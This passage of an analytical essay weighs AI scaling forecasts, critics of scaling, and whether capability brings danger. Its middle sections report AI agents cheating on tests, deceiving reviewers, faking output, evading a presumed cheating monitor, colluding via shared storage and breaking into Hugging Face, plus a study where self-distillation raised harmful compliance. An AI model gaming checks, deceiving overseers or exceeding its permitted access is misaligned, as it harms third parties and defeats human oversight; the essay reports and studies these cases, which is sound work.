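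Later results exceeded the ceiling implied by this S-curve. Such a curve is at half its ceiling at its midpoint. GPT-5 reached 214 minutes two months after the midpoint, so the ceiling is at most about seven hours. METR later put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, lists this forecast first among its examples of trends that people wrongly expected to level off.

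Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It treats a time horizon as roughly the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. They estimated that the base-model curve reached its midpoint in November 2024 and that the reasoning curve would reach its midpoint in June 2026. They also proved that a product of several such curves, spaced out in time, grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as one component after another levels off, and finally hardly at all. If this describes AI, the exponential trend can continue only while researchers keep finding new components.

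METR's chart can't be used to test this second model because, as Fithian notes, the chart ended with Mythos in May 2026. Epoch AI's index kept rising until September without slowing, but an S-curve climbs fastest around its midpoint, so three more months of gains are little evidence either way. The conference version of the paper still has a much firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, although the aim stated in its abstract is to highlight how fragile exponential forecasts are.

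### Evidence besides the curve

Forecasters do better when they know what produces a trend. Epidemiologists can estimate when an epidemic will level off because they know how quickly the infection spreads and how many people can still catch it. AI forecasters can estimate when inputs such as chips and electricity will become scarce. But nobody fully understands why scaling laws hold, so nobody can calculate the point at which more input would stop producing more ability.

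*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a forum post by someone with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, argues that AI learns mostly from what people have written and should therefore level off near the sum of human knowledge. Going further requires new discoveries, and those require experiments, which are slow however fast the computer is. Programs that play Go avoided this problem because a computer can simulate the game perfectly.

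Commenters replied that scaling laws describe only one kind of algorithm, and that better ones must be possible because people learn from far less data than language models do. One commenter also expected an S-curve, but thought it would level off far above human ability, because human brains are limited by neurons that fire no more than about 100 times a second and by the need for a baby's head to fit through the birth canal.

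The point about experiments is convincing for drug research. It is much weaker for mathematics and software, where a computer can check the results and where recent models have improved most. If both sides are partly right, present methods may stop early in some subjects and go very far in others.

If scores on a particular test stay flat as models grow, that is better evidence of a ceiling than the trend in average scores across many tests. Flat scores can reveal a missing ability long before overall progress slows.

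### What the critics say is missing

Many AI researchers doubt that scaling is enough. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76% of the 475 researchers in a March 2025 survey thought scaling current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Yann LeCun, François Chollet, Gary Marcus and Ilya Sutskever have each said what they think is missing.

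LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks, and was Meta's chief AI scientist. He argues that language models lack a world model, an internal model of how things behave that lets a system predict the results of its actions. A Vietnamese news report, *"Bố già AI" bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*, gives the figures he uses to compare a language model's training data with what a child sees. A large model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, or 60 terabytes at three bytes each. Over about 16,000 waking hours, a four-year-old's eyes have sent the brain roughly 100 terabytes, at two megabytes a second. LeCun concludes that text can't replace this source of learning about the physical world. But bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn, because each moment of sight is nearly identical to the one before, and children born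 blind grow up intelligent on far fewer bytes.

One of LeCun's specific predictions failed quickly. In January 2022 he told Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Language models soon answered such questions correctly. GPT-6 Astra has since done something closer to what he says is missing. ARC Prize observed that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and developed its own shorthand for them. Still, these are simple, turn-based games, very different from physical tasks such as folding a shirt. LeCun left Meta to build world models at a new company, AMI, and in July 2026 was still calling language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

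Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, says that models cannot adapt to novelty. A model that has memorised many skills can do well on familiar tests and still fail on a problem unlike anything in its training. His best evidence was his ARC benchmark, introduced in 2019. Models had grown enormously since then, yet The Decoder reported that GPT-4.5 scored only about 10% and people over 95%. *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025) concluded that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization".

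Chollet seems to have been right about pretraining but too pessimistic about the industry. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. By the time *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated the remark, OpenAI's Astra had done very well on ARC Prize's newest test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games that come without instructions and require no language or outside knowledge, so a player has to discover the goal by exploring. Astra is a reasoning model, so its success doesn't contradict Chollet's narrower claim about pretraining, and ARC Prize cautioned that it doesn't prove general intelligence. But it shows that companies working on language models could find what pretraining lacks much sooner than his remark suggested.

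Marcus, a psychologist, has concentrated on reliability. He argues that neural networks make errors no sensible person would make, and that they also need explicit symbolic reasoning. Mitchell recounts that after a program beat the best human players at Go, Marcus pointed out that charades would be much harder for a machine because it takes acting, language and an understanding of other minds. His March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* was wrong as a forecast of stalled progress, since Google announced PaLM the next month and OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later.

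Marcus's complaint about reliability has held up better. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, at about five hours for a 50% success rate but only 42 minutes for 80%. The LessWrong reanalysis put the second figure at about 5 minutes, because some tasks of any given length are much harder than average and pull the success rate down. That low figure puzzled a METR researcher, and a statistician who works with METR got results about twice as high as METR's own. Even Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticizes METR's tasks as unrealistic, accepts that horizons at 80% have risen at a similar rate to those at 50%. So reliability on these tasks lags but is still improving. Developers have also adopted part of Marcus's remedy, since models now write and run ordinary programs and use software to check proofs. He still maintains that neural networks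 alone are not enough.

Sutskever is a more surprising critic, because he co-founded OpenAI and did as much as anyone to promote scaling. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that research must now lead again, this time with much bigger computers. He said that models generalise far worse than people do, and he thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform everything. If training compute grows fourfold a year, that increase will take a little over three years, so nobody can check his prediction before about 2029. His claim about research already looks reasonable, since new methods produced much of the progress of 2025 and 2026. He has founded a company, Safe Superintelligence, to do the research he thinks is necessary.

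### The record of predicted walls

People who predicted that AI would soon hit a limit have often been wrong. Kaplan and colleagues suspected a limit for language models, and Georgetown analysts projected a shortage of chips for 2025, but neither stopped progress. Astral Codex Ten describes similar mistaken forecasts in other fields. Energy forecasters predicted year after year that additions of solar power would level off, and the United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off too.

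Alexander suggests Lindy's law as a default for anyone who doesn't know what drives a trend. It says the trend should last, on average, about as long again as it already has. In the version he uses, a trend that has run for T years has a T / (T + t) chance of running for at least t more. After seven years, scaling would have a 78% chance of continuing for at least two more years and a 50% chance of continuing for at least seven more.

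The rule can fail badly. Alexander also discusses the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engines. An American spy plane set the present record in 1976, 73 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. The rule would then have given even odds that the record would keep rising until 2049, but nobody has beaten the 1976 record.

A list of failed predictions does not show that there is no ceiling, either. Suppose somebody starts with a 50% chance that there is no ceiling within the next ten doublings, and a 5% chance of a ceiling at each of the ten. After five doublings without trouble, the chance that there is no ceiling within the ten has risen to 67%, but the chance of a ceiling at the next doubling has also risen, from 5% to nearly 7%. In this example, past success is a good reason to expect the trend to go further, but not to think that the next doubling is safer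 than the last.

Optimists have a poor record too. Mitchell's examples include Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, who said in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Dreyfus went too far in the other direction. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked him for arguing that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong, and robots now play it. Since both sides have been wrong so often, the reasons behind a forecast matter more than the record of similar forecasts.

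### What a new method would change

Some people who agree that something is missing still expect AGI soon. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has listed memory, consistent reasoning and the ability to keep learning from experience as unsolved problems. In October 2026 he expected AGI by 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. The previous December he had said it was 5 to 10 years away. Sutskever guessed in his 2025 interview that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

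The need for a new method would weaken Branwen's argument about timing, because a company can't plan a discovery the way it can plan to buy ten times as many chips. If present methods stalled, scaling curves would no longer give even a rough date for much more capable systems. The two or three major methods found so far are too few to show whether the next is one year away or twenty, so people might have decades to prepare.

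They might also get less warning. Companies would already own data centres built for the old methods, so they could run a newly discovered method on enormous computing capacity almost at once. This would be a hardware overhang like the one Jones described in 2020, but caused by a missing idea rather than a lack of interest. Reasoning training, which helped GPT-5 outperform GPT-4.5 with less compute, was a small example.

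LeCun's lack of alarm doesn't depend on present methods reaching a limit, since his company is trying to build systems that go beyond language models. He told Emily Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He blamed bad design for recent incidents in which AI agents got out of their test environments, and called the incidents "totally preventable". A reader who accepts his case against language models could still be alarmed about whatever replaces them, unless they also share his confidence that engineers can keep it under control.

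## Does greater ability mean greater danger?

A system could do every kind of intellectual work better than people and still harm nobody, as long as it did only what its users asked and they asked for nothing harmful. Someone who expects very capable systems to be dangerous in themselves therefore needs four more premises:

1. The systems pursue goals.
2. Some of those goals conflict with human interests.
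3. Developers fail to notice or correct the conflict.
4. The systems gain the means to do serious harm.

The curves for loss, test scores and time horizons don't supply any of these. A system has a goal in this sense, even without feelings, if it keeps changing what it does to reach the same result when circumstances change, as a chess program does within a game.

Greater ability affects the fourth premise most directly, because skill at breaking into computers is itself a means of doing harm. It could make the third premise more or less likely, because a more capable model may follow its developers' intentions better but may also be better at hiding when it doesn't. The first two premises depend mainly on how developers train a model and what work they give it.

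The argument that people could misuse AI to cause harm needs fewer premises than the argument that AI could pursue harmful goals of its own. Somebody has to want to do harm, get hold of a capable system and overcome the defences. The user supplies the goals, and there have always been people with harmful ones.

### Branwen's argument about agency

Branwen discussed the first premise in an appendix to *The Scaling Hypothesis*. He thought agency might appear with scale even in a model trained only to predict, though some people hoped to build "tool AIs" that would answer questions or make predictions but never pursue goals.

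The simpler part of Branwen's argument concerns human writing, which is full of people pursuing goals. To predict what a general or a salesman will write next, it helps to represent what that person is trying to achieve. A model that can do this can also write the plan such a person would make, and other software can carry it out. In Branwen's example, SayCan, a language model turned a request for a can of Coke into steps that a robot then performed. He argued that a sufficiently accurate simulation of an agent is an agent. He also pointed out that people connected GPT-3 to web browsers almost as soon as OpenAI gave them access in July 2020.

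Developers might try to avoid this by training on physics instead of human text, but Branwen doubted that it would work. To predict where a river will flow, a person can calculate the movement of every current, or can treat the river as if it were trying to find the easiest way downhill. Physicists use a similar shortcut for light, by finding the path that takes the least time. Both shortcuts involve choosing a system, deciding what quantity it minimises and working out which course would minimise it. The same procedure works for predicting animals and people. For a network that had to model many different systems, learning this one procedure might be easier than learning a separate trick for each.

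Branwen admitted that a network would learn the general procedure only if it were useful enough. A network that models only Pluto's orbit can memorise the orbit, and he couldn't say whether adding a few thousand other planetary systems would make the procedure worth learning. He argued that agency is possible in such models but had no estimate of when it would appear.

Using the idea of a goal is also different from having one. A forecaster may find it useful to think of a hurricane as seeking warm water without adopting that goal. Branwen's physics argument explains why a model might represent goals, but it needs a further step to show that those goals would govern what the model does.

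### Playing a role and having an aim

A model trained on human text that continues a villain's speech will continue a nurse's just as readily if the prompt changes. Any aims it shows belong to the character and end when the text does. The most feared kind of AI would pursue one goal across conversations, gather resources for it and resist correction. Learning to predict text does not obviously produce such behaviour.

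Branwen described GPT as an agent that cares only about playing roles. The writer janus found this unnatural and compared it to calling physics an agent that cares only about applying its laws. Branwen accepted the comparison, because treating physics that way is the shortcut he had in mind. His reply defends the description as useful, but it doesn't show that the model has any lasting aim beyond the role.

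A role that a model plays can last long enough to do damage. An agent that works on one task for a week may keep the same aim throughout. Developers also no longer train models by prediction alone, but use reinforcement learning as well, which rewards models for getting results.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how consistently models go wrong. They usually put each question to a model at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

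error = bias² + variance

A model's error is bias when it keeps choosing the same wrong answer and variance when its wrong answers are scattered. "Error-incoherence" is the share of error that comes from variance. A system that competently pursued the wrong goal should show mostly bias.

This share rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Longer attempts had a higher share even when the researchers compared them with shorter attempts at the same question. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, about being disconnected, it responded differently almost every time.

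In Qwen3, a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but more scattered errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that very capable systems may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

This is some of the best evidence against the first premise in its strong form. If a larger model's error falls from 40 to 20 while the share of error due to variance rises from 50% to 75%, the consistent part of the error falls from 20 to 5. But a wrong exam answer is a poor proxy for a harmful goal, and the largest Qwen3 model is small compared with the leading systems of 2026. The researchers also found that combining several answers made the errors less scattered, so a group of agents that check one another's work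 might behave more consistently than any single member.

### Safety and size

OpenAI's early work with human feedback showed that training can matter more than size. Newer research suggests that larger models can be safer at first but easier to make unsafe later.

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes an experiment on six Qwen3 models, the smallest with 0.6 billion parameters. The researchers added a harmless-looking cue, the word "Excellent", to harmful requests, trained each model on its own answers (self-distillation) and repeated the process. They then measured how much more readily each model complied with harmful requests.

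Before this training, the larger models were better behaved, tending to comply less than the smaller ones. Afterwards, compliance increased more in larger models. The smallest became slightly less compliant, while the largest rose by 64% on one test and 65% on another, almost as high as the tests could measure. This is probably because larger models respond more strongly to cues in a prompt, which gives the next round of training more to reinforce. The same sensitivity presumably helps them follow good instructions. The experiment covers one family of models and an artificial kind of training, so it shows that a risk can grow with size, but not how often developers run into it.

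Evidence from the leading models is less controlled but closer to real use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* found cheating in at least 16% of the successful runs on tasks that take people eight hours or more. For example, agents searched for hidden test cases or wrote programs that modified themselves. The report also found deception in about 25 of the 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour it analysed, and in five of these the agent's actions could have fooled a user who looked closely. In a case from one of Anthropic's safety reports, an agent widened a margin of error so that a cheated result would "look plausible" to a human reviewer.

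The 16% doesn't show that models cheat more as they improve. Suppose an agent succeeds by cheating in 2% of runs, whatever the task, and succeeds honestly in 80% of runs on short tasks but only 10% on long ones. Cheating then accounts for about 2% of its successes on short tasks and 17% on long ones, although its tendency to cheat is the same on both. The high figure is still a practical problem, because people will want to use agents for the tasks on which honest success is rare. METR links the cheating to reinforcement learning that rewards the outcome rather than honest effort.

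### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, study the agents' records on its premises for six days. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

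OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws. OpenAI intended them to work separately and told them to use only the flaw specified in each task. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited that way. About 1,200 agents, many stuck on impossible tasks, found a shared storage system where they could leave one another messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

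The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. Within hours, they had found a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks. From the paper describing ExploitGym, they inferred that a program would inspect their records for cheating, and they looked for details of how it worked so they could defeat it. Hugging Face was a possible source. There was no such inspection, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers. Wijk and colleagues used software to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found that 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts, and 21 in helping other agents.

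Knowing they were being tested did not make the agents behave better, and some tried to deceive the examiner. At least a fifth showed clear interest in tampering with their own records, and about 7% faked some output in small experiments. In every case the investigators saw, agents that reasoned about tampering were targeting the automated scorer, not people.

The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack joined in.

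A drive for high scores doesn't fully explain what the agents did. Some gave up their remaining chance of passing to run experiments that could help only the others. An OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which may explain this, but the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose. It also left open whether the agents would have done something worse. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work.

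Claims about the motives also call for caution, because the records were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. About 5% of the agents involved ran on that same model, and the rest ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The investigators warned that GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries might be too charitable, and that they could not rule out deliberate deception.

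Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objects to describing the attack in terms of a conspiracy or an AI civilisation. She argues that words such as "wanting" bring in assumptions about sentience and distract from OpenAI's inadequate safeguards. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". Both can be right, because inadequate safeguards are the third premise. The agents did not need an inner life to keep trying different methods until they got into someone else's servers.

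The attack met all four premises in a limited form. The agents pursued a result, that result conflicted with Hugging Face's interests, OpenAI did not stop them in time, and they had the skill and the stolen credentials to get in. The records contain no evidence that the agents had an aim that outlasted the test.

A more capable model can be more dangerous even if it breaks the rules less often. Suppose one model breaks the rules in 1% of long tasks, and in one in 1,000 of those cases it is skilled enough to break into an outside company's systems. Its successor breaks the rules half as often but can break in during one in ten of those cases. The first model causes an average of one break-in per 100,000 tasks and the second causes one per 2,000, which is 50 times as many.

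### When people supply the goal

The best 2026 evidence on misuse also comes from hacking. Google reported with high confidence that attackers had used an AI model to find and exploit a previously unknown flaw and get round two-factor authentication. The newsletter Resilient Cyber called this the first documented case of its kind.

Tests suggest more cases will follow. Anthropic's Claude Mythos solved 73% of the expert-level hacking challenges set by the UK's AI Security Institute. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step intrusion, which the institute estimates would take a human team 20 hours. But the Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos reveals about the future of cybersecurity* notes that the model is strongest on widely used open-source software and weakest on custom-built, old and industrial systems. It stalled in a simulation of an industrial network. The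 systems that run factories and power stations may therefore be harder for it to attack than a web browser, though their obscurity is a weak defence against models that keep improving.

Companies' own claims need checking. Mozilla announced that Mythos had led to 271 bug fixes in one version of its Firefox browser. The security notice for that version listed 41 vulnerabilities and credited Claude for only three, according to an analysis recommended by the newsletter Resilient Cyber. Some of the gap may exist because not every bug is a security flaw and one entry can cover several bugs. The newsletter still judged that the change in ability was real.

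Defenders can use the same ability. A Microsoft system that combines several AI agents found 16 new flaws in Windows networking software, four of them critical. But after finding a flaw, defenders have to write a repair, test it and get everybody to install it, and an attacker needs only one flaw that remains open. Resilient Cyber reported that when American officials called in the heads of the largest banks to discuss Mythos, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched.

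The danger from biological weapons is harder to judge from test scores than the danger from cyberattacks. If a model writes a working program to break into a network, someone only has to run it, but a person who gets correct answers about a virus still has to obtain the materials and succeed in the laboratory. An exam can't measure how often that person would fail.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case that ability need not bring danger. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades. They distinguish the invention of a method from the products people build with it and from institutions' slow adoption of those products. Where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do.

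In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's ability from its power, which depends on outside factors such as access, permission and money. They argue that a model can't get past these limits by improving its own design, so even self-improving AI would not simply take over. In their view, harm arises when people deploy a system, and deployment gives companies, regulators and users many chances to intervene. They also think developers can control a system without first giving it the right aims, and that doing so "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

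They don't expect AI's abilities to hit a wall. When readers became more sympathetic to their view after a disappointing GPT-5, they replied that a single release should not affect how people judge it. Their argument is unusually important for judging Branwen's because it could be right even if every scaling curve continues.

Some history supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described what AI would be like in 2026. They call his predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but he mostly got the direction of its social effects wrong, as he conceded. When they wrote in 2025, the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened, while the harm that chatbots did to some users' mental health had surprised almost everybody. A capability curve is therefore a poor guide to harm, since it can lead people to overestimate some harms and miss others.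 Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb and recover from harms that nobody foresaw.

*AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress accelerates until it produces superintelligence, takes the opposite view. Scott Alexander, one of its authors, wrote a long reply that treats self-improvement as a central point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he had mostly not addressed their argument, because they think the bottlenecks lie outside the technology. *AI is not normal technology* argues that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies.

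The limits may also constrain some people more than others. For example, a hospital needs approval before it relies on a new system, while a thief can use one without asking. Institutions could themselves weaken as AI spreads, even if every system follows its rules. A government that raised most of its money by taxing AI profits, for instance, would depend less on its citizens' work and have less reason to listen to them.

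### What 2026 adds to the dispute

The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for the claim that risks arise at deployment, since it happened in a company's internal tests and mostly involved a model no customer had used. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that OpenAI deployed its agents, in the sense that matters, when it ran them on machines with a route to the internet. But by that definition, deployment begins long before most regulators and users can intervene. Toner (2026) wrote in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that the attack exposed a "huge blind spot" in AI policy. She runs Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board.

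The attack is mixed evidence about control. The agents got in partly through ordinary security failures, including working credentials left exposed on the internet. Preventing such failures takes no scientific breakthrough, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but one of the world's leading AI companies did not prevent them despite having every reason to be careful. External limits eventually helped. Most of the agents stopped on 12 July, probably because an outside process shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

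The Trump administration had made OpenAI and Anthropic limit their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release. By that measure the newest public models are better behaved, but the limits also unexpectedly prevented Hugging Face from using them to defend itself, and it had to turn to Chinese models instead, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open security tools, which Platformer regards as mostly a lobbying effort.

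SANS, a security training organisation, draws a similar lesson from a government order restricting a leading model. It argues that the order mainly slowed defenders who had built the model into their daily work, because skilled attackers had already combined several weaker models into capable systems. The order also showed that a government can switch off a company's most capable model overnight, so institutions do have the power over AI that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

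## When is alarm a reasonable response to an extrapolation?

A government can restrict a dangerous AI model quickly, but only after someone decides the danger is real. In October 2017, Yudkowsky predicted in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no sign short of a working AGI would be clear enough for everyone to accept it and feel able to act without looking foolish. If he is right, people have to decide how alarmed to be from ambiguous evidence, such as a scaling curve.

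### Smoke without an alarm

Yudkowsky starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. A lone student responded 75% of the time, but one sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. People apparently watch others to see whether to worry, while trying to look calm themselves.

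A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yudkowsky could not remember an alarm that had meant a real fire. But everyone hears an alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He thinks AI will produce many warning signs but nothing that works like an alarm, because people can always explain an impressive result either as progress towards general intelligence or as evidence that the task was easier than it looked, which turned out to be true of chess when Deep Blue won.

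Yudkowsky doesn't expect experts to see AGI coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran the first reactor. Yudkowsky chose these examples to suit his argument, and Herbert Simon was just as wrong in the other direction when he made a forecast in 1960 that expected AI too soon. Still, the examples show that even the people closest to an invention can misjudge it badly.

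Yudkowsky once asked a panel of leading researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said that no robot would put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other said that no program would score 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what pronouns refer to. The best result at the time was 50 to 60%. Within months, a paper reported up to 70%, which didn't refute the prediction. Yudkowsky's point was that people who struggle to say what is impossible in two years can't be confident about what is impossible in ten.

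Yudkowsky also cites a survey of 352 researchers. Those asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Those asked about every occupation gave the same chance within 121 years. Yudkowsky concludes that the researchers had no real model of progress. A commenter suggested a less damning explanation for some of the gap. The survey had first asked the second group about a series of specific occupations, and they may have felt that each answer should be later than the last.

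Branwen used the fire-alarm argument against AI experts in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. He wrote that eminent researchers in the mid-2010s routinely explained why neural networks would fail, and that few later admitted their mistake. He asked anyone who still saw almost no chance of AGI within a few decades whether they had predicted in writing what GPT-3 could do, and "What specific task, what specific number" would change their minds. He compared their tone with that of a 1940 *Scientific American* article that told readers not to worry about an atomic bomb, although Britain had already started work on one.

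Branwen is right that reassurance is worthless if an expert would give it whether or not scaling worked. But worthless reassurance isn't evidence of danger, and some critics did commit to views that could be tested. LeCun named something he thought no model could learn from text. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, proposed "canaries", warning signs that would show AGI was approaching. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, objected that people should worry well before these signs appear if there might not be ample time between them and AGI.

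Katja Grace (2021), who leads the research group AI Impacts, agreed with Yudkowsky that embarrassment makes people slow to react, but doubted that fire alarms solve the problem. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, a person surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room while a fire alarm rang. In another film, people heard an alarm and waited for someone to tell them what to do. A fire at a Woolworths store in 1979 killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where diners had been unusually reluctant to leave.

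Grace thinks people usually respond to danger without any such signal. Someone asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, someone goes to look, and people become more or less concerned depending on what they find. Public concern about the ozone layer developed in much the same way. A few scientists were worried and investigated, and after the US National Academy of Sciences backed them in 1976, several countries banned the chemicals responsible. Concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, also began with a few people. Their concern led to the Asilomar conference, although other scientists opposed them until the end.

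The lack of an alarm doesn't mean people should act before the evidence convinces them. Grace advises them to allow for how embarrassment affects their judgement, and then to read the evidence as it arrives. She also points out that fire alarms exist because people build them. A committee can decide years ahead which result should trigger a halt, when nobody would look frightened for proposing one. Grace suggests, perhaps not entirely seriously, that alarms should sound in every building when GPT-7 appears and continue until the authorities have checked that it is safe.

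Her account of how societies respond to danger is more convincing than Yudkowsky's, but gradual concern helps only if the danger also develops gradually. If AI's abilities double every few months, a ten-year debate could reach the right conclusion too late.

### Expecting to be frightened later

A person may also have to decide how worried to be before the evidence arrives. Joseph Carlsmith, who estimated the brain's computing power, discussed this in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He had noticed that each new model made people much more worried, and that his own fears had grown even when a model was about as good as he had expected. Someone who expects a better model to arrive and frighten them should already be partly worried.

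This follows from a rule of probability. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold after seeing the next piece of evidence, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to evidence that would raise their estimate of a catastrophe to 30%. If the evidence doesn't appear, their estimate will be some other number, x. Today's estimate should therefore be:

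0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × x = 15% + 0.5x

Suppose someone puts the risk at 5% today, but also thinks there is a 50% chance of seeing frightening evidence that would raise their estimate to 30%. These numbers are inconsistent. Today's estimate has to be at least 15%, which is half of 30%, even if it would fall to zero without the evidence. To keep the 5%, they would have to give the frightening evidence no more than a one-in-six chance, or expect it to raise their estimate to no more than 10%.

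It also follows that nobody should think their estimate has more than a one-in-ten chance of rising tenfold. Carlsmith applies this to the philosopher David Thorstad's estimate that the chance of catastrophe is one in five million. Anyone who believes that number should be at least 99.99% sure that their estimate will never reach 0.2%. Thorstad later called his figure too generous and doubted that such estimates made much sense.

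Carlsmith had made a similar mistake himself. In 2021 he gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then. Together, these figures implied that he would be about 92% confident of people surviving such AI if it existed. But when he imagined facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more frightened than that. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

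The rule allows some predictable increases in worry. In an example Carlsmith borrowed from Grace, people in a boat think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them, so their chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. They will probably see no sign, and their estimate will then rise to 10%. Someone who expects AGI but thinks it will probably be safe is in a similar position. They can coherently expect to become slightly more worried as it gets closer, but not to jump from 8% to 50%.

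Carlsmith's main example was GPT-6, which did not exist yet. Suppose a reader was 80% sure that it would be "scary smart", and would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it was and 10% if it wasn't. That reader should already have put the overall chance at 42%. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. If someone expected a model about that capable and their estimate still rose sharply when it appeared, they were probably too calm before or overreacted afterwards, unless they were responding to other news, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

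This reasoning applies to beliefs, but fear often depends on how vivid a danger is, which can have little to do with how likely it is. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem much more likely once they board, but this is no reason to raise their estimate beforehand. Carlsmith had a similar experience when he read about 25 AI characters who held a Valentine's Day party in a simulated village. It made him feel that he might be living in a simulation himself, although he had fully expected somebody to do an experiment like this. On AI, he generally trusts his future self more than his present self, because he will have seen more evidence by then. This is a judgement about his own character, and someone who panics easily might reasonably decide otherwise.

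A commenter objected that nobody really has a probability for everything they might later believe. Carlsmith largely agrees, and says that someone whose old estimate was careless should admit it instead of staying close to it for consistency. The rule is still a useful check on anyone who says they aren't worried yet. They can ask what evidence would worry them, how much it would worry them, and how likely they are to see it.

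### Arguments that work in any year

Alarmed people should also be able to answer Branwen's question about what would change their minds. In 2018 Carlsmith overheard one of them say that they would accept empirical arguments for concern, but only theoretical arguments for comfort. Someone who reasons like this expects empirical evidence only to raise their estimate, which breaks the rule about averages.

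Headroom alone also can't show that the danger is close, because the same argument could have been made in any decade. Computers in 1960 were even further below the physical limits than today's, so anyone alarmed by headroom alone should have been more alarmed then, even though the danger didn't arrive in the next sixty years.

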